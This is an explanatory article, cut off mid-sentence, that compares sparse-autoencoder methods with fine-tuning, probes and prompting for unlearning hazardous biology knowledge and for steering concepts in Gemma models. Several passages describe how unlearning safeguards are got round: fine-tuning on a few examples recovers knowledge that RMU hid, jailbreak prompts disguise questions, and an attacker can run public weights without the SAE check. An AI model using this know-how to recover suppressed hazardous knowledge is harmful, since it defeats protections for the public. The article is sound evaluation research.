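# Sparse autoencoders tested on unlearning and steering against simpler methods

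## What a sparse autoencoder is and how it can be put to use

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to make those states easier to interpret. It rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. People can often tell what a dictionary entry represents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet and found entries for the Golden Gate Bridge, sarcasm and errors in code. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. The uses its supporters hoped for include fixing hallucinations, debugging unexpected behaviour and preventing deception by autonomous AI agents, all mentioned by Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024)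 in *Gemma Scope*.

For some years researchers compared SAEs mainly by scores computed on the SAE itself. These scores don't measure whether an SAE helps with a practical task, which two groups tested directly. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from small models. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods at detecting and steering 500 concepts.

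### Activations

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is an activation, a vector $x$ with $n$ coordinates. Most of the SAEs in these tests take activations from the residual stream as input. The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

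SAE research rests on the hypothesis that a model represents a concept as a direction in this space, so that a text about baseball would move the activation along a baseball direction. Individual neurons are poor candidates for these directions because each is typically active for many unrelated things. One explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has coordinates by using directions that are almost perpendicular to one another. This works because few concepts matter at once. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a plain-language announcement, gives the example of a model that draws on the concept of relativity for a question about Einstein, but probably not for a text about omelettes, where it draws on the concept of eggs.

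### Encoder, decoder and objective

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths, and the decoder turns that list back into an activation:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are matrices of learned weights, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$. There are $M$ features, far more than the $n$ coordinates of the activation. Feature $i$ consists of a row of the encoder, which determines its strength $f_i(x)$, and a column $d_i$ of the decoder, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ keeps the strengths from going negative and sets most of them to zero. Lieberum and colleagues use JumpReLU,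 which leaves a strength unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature and otherwise sets it to zero. A feature "fires" on a token when its strength there is above zero.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over activations from billions of tokens of ordinary text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0 .$$

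The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second counts the features that fire, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much each one adds to the loss. Earlier SAEs used the sum of the feature strengths instead (the L1 penalty), because a count has no useful gradient for training.

This objective does not refer to any task. It doesn't include a list of concepts, measure how pushing along $d_i$ changes the model's output, or reward a feature for catching every mention of a pathogen. Google DeepMind presents this as an advantage, because researchers don't tell the SAE which features to look for and so find structure they did not predict. However, the dictionary may also lack a feature for a concept that a user cares about. Templeton and colleagues saw a systematic relationship between how common a concept is and how large a dictionary must be to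 contain a feature for it. A rare and dangerous topic contributes little to an average over ordinary text, so an SAE can reach a very low loss without isolating it.

### How researchers scored SAEs

Researchers had no task to judge SAEs by, so they relied on proxy metrics, which are scores measured on the SAE that stand in for its usefulness. Four of these metrics appear repeatedly.

- **Reconstruction loss** is the average squared error. Researchers often divide it by the error of always guessing the mean activation, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is worthless.
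- **L0** is the average number of features that fire per token. Lower means sparser. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues had up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 fired on an average token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.
- **Loss added** is the rise in the language model's own prediction error when the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$ and the rest of the model runs as usual.
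- **Label quality** measures how well a written description predicts when a feature fires. A language model writes the description, a language model then uses it to guess the feature's strength on each token, and the score is the correlation between the guesses and the truth.

These numbers can make an SAE look better than it is. A common variant of loss added, "loss recovered", puts the original model at 100% and a model whose activation has been replaced by zeros at 0%. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues report in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that Gemma-7B's normal loss is 2.54 and that zeroing the residual stream at layer 20 raises it to 19.59. An SAE that raised the loss by a third, to 3.39, would still recover 95%. Farrell and colleagues measured a rise of about that size, 0.86, when they put SAE reconstructions into the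 small model Gemma 2 2B. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that the zero baseline is weak and suggest reporting the raw rise in loss.

The L1 penalty makes an SAE systematically underestimate how strongly features fire, because training can lower the penalty by making every estimate slightly too small. This side effect is called shrinkage. The Gated SAE, introduced in a 2024 paper, separates the decision about which features fire from the estimate of how strongly they fire, and applies the penalty only to the decision. It needed about half as many firing features as the older design for a comparable reconstruction, even though the older design had a dictionary 50% larger to equalise the training compute. That was a big gain on the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, which was how the field measured progress at the time.

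The Gated design hardly changed readability. Twelve raters scored 342 features as 0 (uninterpretable), 1 (maybe) or 2 (interpretable), without knowing which design each came from. The Gated features scored 0.13 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The researchers did not measure performance on any downstream task, and they thought it possible that readability is only weakly related to usefulness for tasks such as steering. Lieberum and colleagues likewise wrote that there was "no consensus" on a reliable metric of SAE quality. The people who built these tools knew they were using proxies, but for a while they had little else to optimise. Evidence on how well the proxies predict usefulness came later.

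### The encoder as detector, the decoder as lever

An SAE can be used in two ways, one for each half. To detect a concept, a researcher picks the feature whose label matches it, runs the encoder over a text, and reads off $f_i(x)$ at each token. The highest value can serve as a score for the whole text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) therefore treats an SAE as a large set of linear classifiers whose labels nobody knows yet.

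Steering means changing the model's output towards a concept (or away from it), and here the decoder direction does the work. Templeton and colleagues popularised a method called clamping: hold one feature at a chosen value while the model runs. What this does to the activation takes three lines to derive. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Then, exactly,

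$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,d_j + f_i\,d_i + e .$$

Now set feature $i$ to $-c$, leave the other features alone, and add the error back:

$$x' = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,d_j - c\,d_i + e .$$

Subtract the first line from the second, and almost everything cancels:

$$x' - x = -(f_i + c)\,d_i .$$

The other features, the offset and the error cancel out, so the edit uses one number from the encoder and one direction from the decoder, however many features the dictionary holds. Clamping a feature to a negative value gives it a strength the encoder could never produce, since strengths cannot fall below zero. This removes the feature's contribution to the activation and adds one in the opposite direction.

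A two-coordinate example shows how far clamping can move an activation. Let $x = (4,\ 2.5)$, and let feature 1 fire with strength 3 and direction $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and feature 2 with strength 2 and direction $(1,\ 0)$. With a zero offset, the reconstruction is $(3.8,\ 2.4)$ and the error is $(0.2,\ 0.1)$. Clamping feature 1 to 0 adds $-3$ times the feature's direction to the activation, giving $(2.2,\ 0.1)$. Clamping it to $-20$ adds $-23$ times that direction, giving $(-9.8,\ -15.9)$. This second shift is nearly five times as long as the original activation.

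The alternative is plain addition, $x' = x + \alpha d_i$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Wu and colleagues steer this way, as do more recent works such as *Qwen-Scope* (2026) and *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026). With $\alpha = -20$, the toy activation moves to $(-8,\ -13.5)$, which still includes the feature's original strength of 3. Addition shifts every token's activation by the same amount, whereas clamping shifts it more where the feature was stronger, so the feature ends up at the same strength on every token.

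The difference matters most on tokens where the feature is inactive. Addition shifts those by the full $-20$, and so does a clamp applied everywhere. Farrell and colleagues clamp only where the feature is active, so text that never activates it is unchanged. In their method, the encoder determines where to intervene and the decoder determines the direction of the change. This is attractive if the aim is to damage one area of knowledge and spare the rest, but it depends on the feature being active on the right text.

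Some implementations pass on only the edited reconstruction, without adding back the SAE's reconstruction error. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) defines its intervention this way. The model's activations then change by the reconstruction error as well as the intended edit. To avoid this, *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) adds the decoder direction directly.

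### The simpler rivals

An SAE is expensive to train, so its usefulness depends on what people could have done without one.

**Prompting** means giving a language model a written request. A user who wants a poem about baseball can ask for one, or have another language model write an instruction to bring baseball into every answer. To detect a concept, the user asks a language model whether a text contains it. Prompting needs a description of the concept but no labelled examples.

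**Difference-in-means** needs two piles of text, one with the concept and one without. Average the activations over each pile and subtract:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h ,$$

where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sets of activations from the two piles. The result is a direction like any other. Its dot product with a new activation gives a detection score, and adding a multiple of it to the activation steers the model. There is no training beyond taking two averages.

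**A linear probe** uses the same two piles but fits the direction by optimisation. It converts the dot product $w \cdot h$ into a probability that the concept is present, and training adjusts $w$ to make these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A direction that separates the two piles well may not be the one along which the model represents the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen steer with the SAE's decoder instead of its encoder for this reason, and the same caution applies to steering with a probe.

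**Fine-tuning** continues the model's training, which changes its weights. To teach the model to express a concept, Wu and colleagues train it on responses that contain the concept and need no counterexamples. Unlearning usually requires two datasets, a forget set representing what the model should lose and a retain set representing what it should keep.

The main advantage of an SAE over difference-in-means and probes is that it can be trained without labels. This advantage is smaller in practice, because someone still has to find the right feature among thousands or millions. That takes either a reliable description of each feature or a set of examples with and without the concept. An SAE still has the advantage of covering many concepts at once, including some that nobody thought to collect examples for.

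### Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia

Most of the tests use SAEs from Gemma Scope, a free collection that Google DeepMind released in the summer of 2024 for Gemma 2, its family of open language models. The collection has more than 400 SAEs, covering every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models and a few layers of the 27-billion one, with dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to a million features. Training them took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, which is why outside researchers rarely train their own at this scale. Google DeepMind trained nearly all of the SAEs on the base models, but most of the tests use the chat versions. On the 9-billion-parameter chat model, Lieberum and colleagues found that the base-model SAEs raise the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model itself. Google DeepMind released a successor, *Gemma Scope 2*, in December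 2025.

The descriptions come from Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse the features, see the texts that activate each one, and try steering with them. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope* (2024) introduces the collection. Language models wrote these labels because there are millions of features, too many for people to label by hand. Wu and colleagues, who drew their concepts from the labels, warn that they lean towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas. The labels also describe what activates a feature, which, as Arad and colleagues stress, can differ from how the feature changes the output when someone amplifies it.

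## Removing hazardous biology knowledge from a small model

Unlearning usually means fine-tuning. A developer who fine-tunes a model to fail questions about bioweapons cannot easily tell whether the model has lost the knowledge or just stopped showing it. Farrell and colleagues hoped that edits made with SAEs would be easier to check. If a few interpretable features represented the dangerous knowledge, a developer could suppress them and know what the edit had changed.

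### The questions and the filter

Farrell and colleagues used the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 four-option questions on subjects such as dual-use virology and viral vectors. They tested two small chat models from successive generations of Google's Gemma family, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it. They trained their own SAE at layer 9 of 18 for gemma-2b-it and used a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 for gemma-2-2b-it. Both SAEs have about 16,000 features.

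The older model, gemma-2b-it, answers 44.0% of WMDP-Bio correctly. Guessing would give 25%, so many of its right answers could be luck. The researchers therefore kept only the questions that a model answers correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options. This left 172 questions for gemma-2b-it. For gemma-2-2b-it, the paper gives "1522/1273", an evident misprint. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) reports 522 questions for the same model and filter.

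The filter removes questions the model answers correctly by luck, but not those it can answer from clues in the options. The longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions, and options like "All of the above" are usually correct too. When Farrell and colleagues deleted the question and showed gemma-2b-it only the options, it still chose correctly under every ordering for 39 of the 172 questions. Nearly a quarter of the older model's test questions may therefore be poor measures of its biology knowledge.

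The researchers measured side effects by the increase in loss on 50,000 tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages, and by accuracy on part of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a general exam covering 57 subjects. From MMLU they chose high-school US history, geography, college computer science and human ageing because these subjects are unrelated to biology. They again applied the 24-ordering filter, which left 97 questions for the older model and 300 for the newer. Because of this choice of subjects, the exam can't show whether the edited model kept harmless biology knowledge, such as how the immune system works.

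The researchers chose features by comparing how often each one fires on a forget set of bioweapon-related text and a retain set of Wikipedia articles. They discarded any feature that fires on more than 1% of retain tokens, then took those that fire most often on the forget set. For the older model, they also tried a method based on the questions themselves. It uses gradients to estimate how much each feature pushes the model towards the correct option, tests the top 20 with a clamp of −20, and drops those that cause too many wrong answers on MMLU. This method worked slightly better on that model, but it is more likely to overfit to the particular questions.

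### One feature and one question

Feature 9163 of the older model's SAE fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Its activation reaches 10.88 on WMDP-Bio text but only 2.6 on web text. Farrell and colleagues tested it on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, where it fires mainly on the correct option, A. The unmodified model gives A a probability above 0.99.

Clamping the feature to zero has no noticeable effect on the answer, and clamping it to −5 has very little. Between −10 and −15 the probability of A begins to fall and that of C rises to match. At around −20 the model gives C a probability above 0.99. The loss on web text hardly changes over this range, and the unrelated MMLU answers stay the same even with clamps as strong as −30. Clamping randomly chosen features that fire on the same prompt either leaves the answer unchanged or does a lot of damage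 elsewhere.

If the feature held the knowledge, one would expect clamping it to zero to work, but only a strongly negative clamp changes the answer. The model then gives one wrong answer with near certainty, whereas a model that had lost the fact would guess and be right in about 6 of the 24 orderings of the answer choices. The clamp made the model answer this question wrongly in 19 of the 24 orderings, and in between 2 and 24 for other combinations of feature and question. Farrell and colleagues point out that destroying knowledge and replacing it with something false are different outcomes, and they were unsure which is easier or more desirable.

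### Several features against RMU

One feature covers one topic, so unlearning more of WMDP-Bio takes several at once. The comparison method was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which the makers of WMDP published together with the benchmark. RMU fine-tunes the weights of three layers to reduce a loss of roughly this form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h_{\text{new}}^{\text{forget}} - s\,u \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \lVert h_{\text{new}}^{\text{retain}} - h_{\text{old}}^{\text{retain}} \rVert_2^2 .$$

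Here $h$ is an activation on forget or retain text, before or after training, $u$ is a fixed random direction, $s$ is a large number and $\alpha$ is a weight. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless vector. The second term keeps activations on other text close to their original values.

On gemma-2-2b-it, clamping 10 to 20 SAE features unlearned about as much of WMDP-Bio as RMU did. Clamping made the model lose more correct answers on unrelated MMLU questions than RMU did, but it increased loss on web text less. These two measures of side effects probably disagree because the chosen features rarely fire on web text, so averaging over 50,000 tokens dilutes their effect on the tokens where they do fire. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAE training or the intervention would need a large change before the approach could succeed.

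That conclusion applies to SAEs compared with fine-tuning. RMU trains on labelled text with gradients and changes millions of weights, so doing worse than RMU doesn't show that an SAE feature is worse than a direction found by a simpler method. The natural simpler method to test is activation steering with a direction computed from pairs of biology and non-biology prompts. The paper left that comparison to future work.

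### Detector or direction

Clamping a feature at a large negative value adds a long vector to the activation. Perhaps any long vector would ruin the answer, and the SAE contributes only by recognising biology text. Farrell and colleagues had reason to suspect this because an earlier analysis had suggested that RMU works partly by detecting hazardous prompts and then overwriting the activation. To test it, they used the original features only to decide when to intervene. Each time one of them fired, they clamped a randomly chosen feature instead.

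On gemma-2-2b-it, random directions unlearned much less and added more loss than the SAE's decoder directions, so the particular directions mattered. Random directions worked as well as the real ones on the older gemma-2b-it, where the benefit seems to have come from the encoder acting as a detector. The two experiments also differed in SAE, layer and method of choosing features, so it's hard to say what caused the opposite results.

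*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko et al.), a reply from March 2025, also suggests that the features are useful for detection. It used the base version of Gemma 2 2B. Its best method uses ten selected features, most of them about viruses and disease, only as a trigger. When any of them exceeds 0.05, the method clamps a different feature, whose label mentions refusal, to −500. That pushes the model away from the refusal direction, so the method can't be working by making the model decline. Under an adversarial prompt, the edited model produced gibberish.

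They scored methods with a single number. Let $a$ be an accuracy, and let $R$ be the share of above-chance accuracy that survives the edit:

$$R = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{a_{\text{after}} - 0.25}{a_{\text{before}} - 0.25}\right), \qquad \text{score} = R_{\text{MMLU}} \times (1 - R_{\text{WMDP}}) .$$

Khoriaty and colleagues' refusal clamp cut WMDP-Bio accuracy from 58.6% to 27.2%, against 31.5% for RMU, and scored 0.823 to RMU's 0.807. But it also cut accuracy on the MMLU subset from 57.1% to 53.5%, while RMU's was 58.3%. The clamp scored higher because the scoring gives more weight to four points of WMDP-Bio accuracy near the guessing level than to the loss of about 12% of above-chance general knowledge. Few people deploying a model would want to make that trade-off. Their other method, which clamps the biology features themselves as Farrell and colleagues did, scored 0.796, below RMU. Khoriaty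 and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of retain data slightly favours their method on subjects close to biology.

### Clamping only when the text looks hazardous

Muhamed and colleagues made a stronger case with a method they call Dynamic SAE Guardrails. The original clamp acts on any token where a chosen feature fires, even a single stray token in a history question. Their method first looks at the whole text. With $S$ as the set of chosen features and $T$ as the number of tokens, it computes the share of tokens on which at least one chosen feature fires:

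$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f_j(h_t) > 0 \ \text{for some } j \in S \,\big] .$$

If $\rho(x)$ is above a threshold, the method clamps every chosen feature to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise it leaves the model unchanged. The threshold is the 95th percentile of $\rho$ on the retain set, so about one in twenty retain texts triggers clamping. The method also chooses features differently, by comparing each feature's average squared strength on the forget set with that on the retain set.

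The researchers tried many settings for each method and reported the one with the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy that kept at least 99% of the MMLU answers. Later work on SAE design, such as *AbsTopK* (2025), uses the same kind of minimum when scoring unlearning. On the 522 filtered questions, accuracy was 29.6% for the new method, 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for the original SAE clamp. Lack of tuning does not obviously explain RMU's result, since its search covered up to 280 combinations of settings, compared with 48 for the new method.

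Most of the improvement over the original clamp comes from checking the whole text to decide when to clamp. Without this check, clamping the same features beyond −100 also removed the knowledge but lowered MMLU accuracy, which stayed above 99% with the check. The new way of choosing features contributed less, lowering WMDP-Bio accuracy by an average of 8% at equal clamp strength.

The check's task is easy here, though, because it only has to distinguish biology questions from questions on history, geography, computer science and ageing. In one experiment, Muhamed and colleagues used no forget or retain data and chose features by searching Neuronpedia for "Biology". The top 20 features had labels such as "Concepts related to biological processes and systems", with nothing about weapons. Clamping these features still beat RMU, once they had picked the best of nine thresholds. If a general biology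 detector passes the test, the test cannot show that a method removes hazardous biology knowledge in particular.

Their results on another benchmark, MUSE, are better evidence of precision. Its forget and retain sets both consist of BBC news articles, on which they had fine-tuned the model. The score for knowledge of the forget articles fell from 29.5 to 0.4, while the score for the retain articles fell only from 26.8 to 25.7. RMU barely changed either score.

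### Replacing the answer

In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) use SAEs only to detect unwanted knowledge, without clamping any features. For each feature, their method, ARIA, records how often it fires, its highest strength, and its highest strength in the first 64 tokens of the response. A logistic classifier trained on labelled responses turns these numbers into a probability that the model is using the unwanted knowledge. If the probability exceeds a threshold, ARIA replaces the reply with "I don't know". They prove that leakage is at most proportional to the share of hazardous cases the detector misses, and that damage to other abilities is at most proportional to its false alarms. The proof follows almost directly from the design, but it shows that the method's success depends on the detector's accuracy.

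With ARIA, accuracy on WMDP-Cyber, the computer-security part of the benchmark, fell to 0% for both DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Gemma-3-1B-it, while MMLU accuracy fell by 0.5 and 1.4 points. The 0% overstates how much knowledge was removed. The original models scored only 32.8% and 32.2%, about seven points above the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so they had little knowledge to remove. Accuracy fell below the guessing level because the models answer "I don't know", which never matches an option.

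Results on a different benchmark, TOFU, show how far this is from forgetting. Its questions are about fictitious authors, so researchers can train a reference model that never saw the facts. One of its measures is a p-value for whether the unlearned model's answers could have come from such a reference model, so a higher value means a better match. ARIA scored 0.01% and the four weight-changing methods scored between 1.4% and 3.7%, so none came close to the reference model and ARIA was the easiest to tell apart from it.

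### Whether a linear probe would do as well

A linear probe on the raw activations could make the same decision, using the labelled examples that both methods already use to choose features or train a classifier. For ARIA, comparing against such a probe would mean training the same classifier on the raw activations instead of the SAE features. Li and colleagues did not run this comparison, and all their baselines change the model's weights. Muhamed and colleagues did not run it in their main experiments or appendices either. They compared their method with five fine-tuning or weight-editing methods and the original SAE clamp.

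They prove that a threshold on $\rho$ is the best possible detector for a given rate of false alarms. But the proof assumes that the relative likelihood of a text under the forget and retain data depends only on $\rho$. This assumption rules out the possibility that a probe could find anything $\rho$ misses. Google DeepMind's experiments with probes for harmful requests give some reason to expect a probe to do well here.

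Until someone runs the comparison, these results are good evidence for intervening selectively but only weak evidence for SAEs. The SAE versions do have two advantages. The search for "Biology" needed no labelled examples, although prompting needs none either, and people can inspect the detector. When Li and colleagues traced some of ARIA's false alarms, they found features that respond to a style of answering, such as opening with "The correct answer is". The forget examples were full of such phrases, so the classifier had partly learned the style instead of the subject. A probe could learn the same shortcut, and it would be harder to notice.

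Some researchers now also use labels to train the SAE. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) describes SCALPEL, which trains its SAE contrastively so that the unlearning target and background text share fewer features. This may well work better, but it gives up the advantage of training without labels.

### Suppressing knowledge and removing it

Clamping and ARIA both act while the model runs and leave its weights unchanged. Farrell and colleagues say that the original knowledge is still there. These methods can be acceptable when users can reach the model only through a company's servers. They offer no protection once the weights are public, because anyone can run the model without the SAE.

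Changing the weights doesn't guarantee removal either. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, describe an earlier experiment in which RMU lowered a larger model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on just five examples from the retain set raised it back to 62.4%, so RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Feng and colleagues also warn that such attacks can overstate how much knowledge remained, since some teach the model the answers during the test. Conclusions also vary with the format of the questions.

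Muhamed and colleagues tried an attack of this kind by fine-tuning on the WMDP-Bio test questions. RMU alone quickly became ineffective. RMU combined with their SAE check kept accuracy near 25% for all ten epochs (passes through the data). The check alone, on an otherwise unmodified model, weakened gradually. The results with the check apply only if the attacker can't switch it off.

In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) use SAE features to change the model's weights. They first find features that fire more often and more strongly on hazardous text than on harmless text from the same field. They then fine-tune the model to weaken these features on the hazardous text, while penalizing any change to activations on the harmless text. The finished model runs without an SAE. They also measure accuracy on high-school and college biology, which the earlier tests had left out. The table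 gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Method | WMDP-Bio (lower is better) | School and college biology | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untouched | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 |
| | RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 |
| | CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Untouched | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 |
| | RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| | CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 |

RMU lowers scores on ordinary biology by 7 to 9 points, while CRISP lowers them by 1 to 3 for about the same forgetting. This is the best result for SAEs in this line of work. Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings for each method and chose among them using separate validation questions, so the comparison is fairer than most. The margins were smaller on WMDP-Cyber. CRISP still made Llama's text on biology prompts less fluent, lowering its score from 1.24 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 2, though RMU lowered it further, to 0.56.

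In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) also change the model's weights. Their method resembles RMU, but it pushes activations on the text to be forgotten towards directions from features unrelated to the topic and penalises weight changes outside the directions of related features. It lowered accuracy on WMDP-Cyber by 3.2% more than RMU did. When the researchers disguised the questions with jailbreak prompts, such as role-play, accuracy was 13.6% lower than with SAE steering and 2.8% lower than with RMU.

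CRISP's baselines were two fine-tuning methods, RMU and ELM, which both alter whole activations. The gain may therefore come from targeting a few directions, whether or not an SAE supplied them. Training the same way against difference-in-means directions would help settle this. CRISP could also meet its training objective without removing the knowledge, because the SAE stays fixed while the model changes, and the model could learn to represent the same knowledge in a form the SAE no longer detects. Ashuach and colleagues accept that some knowledge may remain and leave attacks designed to extract it to future work.

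## AxBench: detecting and steering 500 concepts

AxBench, a benchmark released by Wu and colleagues in January 2025, compares SAE features with directions computed from labelled examples, which Farrell and colleagues had not done. It also covers prompting and fine-tuning, the methods most people would try first.

### Concepts, examples and scores

The researchers tested layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, using the chat version of each model. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for that layer's Gemma Scope features, such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations". Every concept therefore has an SAE feature that supposedly represents it, so SAEs aren't penalized for missing concepts, though a wrong label counts against them.

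The methods that need labelled data learned from 144 short examples per concept, which cost about $0.008 to produce. In half of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini worked the concept into the response. The other half are ordinary responses from the Gemma model itself.

For detection, each method scored about 72 further texts per concept. Some were hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in an unrelated sense. For a concept about rivers, a hard negative might mention a savings bank. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

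For steering, the model answered ten everyday instructions per concept at each of 14 strengths. Five instructions served to choose the best strength for that concept and the other five to evaluate it. GPT-4o-mini judged every response, giving 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($r$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}} .$$

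Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give $3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5$. A zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero, so a fluent essay on baseball that ignores the question scores zero, as does a good answer that never mentions baseball.

### Results

The table gives averages over the four layers. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method steered better than the SAE, with ties counted as half. The figures come from the paper's table, but the paper's text gives different win rates for two methods.

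| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Win rate against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| SAE, feature chosen with training data | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
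| Bag of words | 0.914 | – | – |

The SAE's main problem in detection was its feature labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the feature that best separated the training examples, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAE usually had a feature that tracked the concept, but it often wasn't the one labeled with that concept.

Even then, the SAE only matched a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text and uses nothing from inside the model. Word counts alone reach 0.914, so the test is easy, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier exploits statistical biases in machine-written text. The detection results are therefore good evidence against the labels but weaker evidence about which leading method is best. Difference-in-means, the probe and ReFT-r1 did not differ significantly. The ranking also changed little when the researchers added 3,600 negatives,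 so that only about 1% of the texts contained the concept.

The steering gap is much larger. Every nonzero score is at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means at most 17% of the SAE-steered responses passed all three criteria, compared with at least 44% of the prompted responses.

Wu and colleagues checked some possible causes. Clamping the feature, as Templeton and colleagues had done, averaged 0.088, which was worse than adding its direction. For the 2-billion-parameter model, they had to use SAEs trained on the base model, but this mismatch probably matters little because the SAE averages for the two model sizes were almost the same. With every method, raising the strength made the responses less relevant to the instruction.

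### One direction for both tasks

ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning) is a method that Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark. It learns a single direction $w$ for each concept and uses it both to detect and to steer. The detection score for token $i$ is $a_i = \max(0,\ w \cdot h_i)$, where $h_i$ is the activation. During training, the method averages the $k$ highest scores in the text and adds that multiple of $w$ to every activation:

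$$h_i' = h_i + \Big( \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} a_j \Big)\, w .$$

Training then adjusts the direction $w$ so that the altered model gives high probability to responses that contain the concept, with a penalty on scores outside the top $k$. The direction must detect the concept, because otherwise the method adds almost nothing, and it must make the model write about the concept when added. At test time, ReFT-r1 steers by simply adding its direction, as the SAE does.

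How well a method detects concepts is a poor guide to how well it steers. The probe, which is trained only to detect, was among the best methods at detection (0.940) and among the worst at steering (0.098). Similarly, choosing SAE features by how well they detect concepts raised AUROC by 0.22 but slightly lowered the steering score.

The paper's subtitle, *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*, is true of only some baselines. SAEs lost narrowly to difference-in-means, which beat them on 58.7% of concepts, and lost heavily to prompting. They steered better than the linear probe and the direction along which the positive examples vary most, which scored 0.105. These wins mean little because every method in that group failed on most responses.

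The low price of the examples also weakens the case for SAEs based on their covering many concepts at once. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means directions for all 16,000 labels in a Gemma Scope list. At $0.008 per label, the data would cost about $130. The list came from an SAE, though, so this approach works only for someone who already knows which concepts to cover.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

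Arad and colleagues replied that AxBench had tested the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which mainly make the model more likely to produce particular words. An input feature may therefore have an accurate Neuronpedia label and still be useless for steering.

To tell the two apart, they multiply a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into word predictions. The 20 tokens with the highest values form a list $\ell$. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in $\ell$. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They then take the token from $\ell$ that the model now ranks highest, and compute

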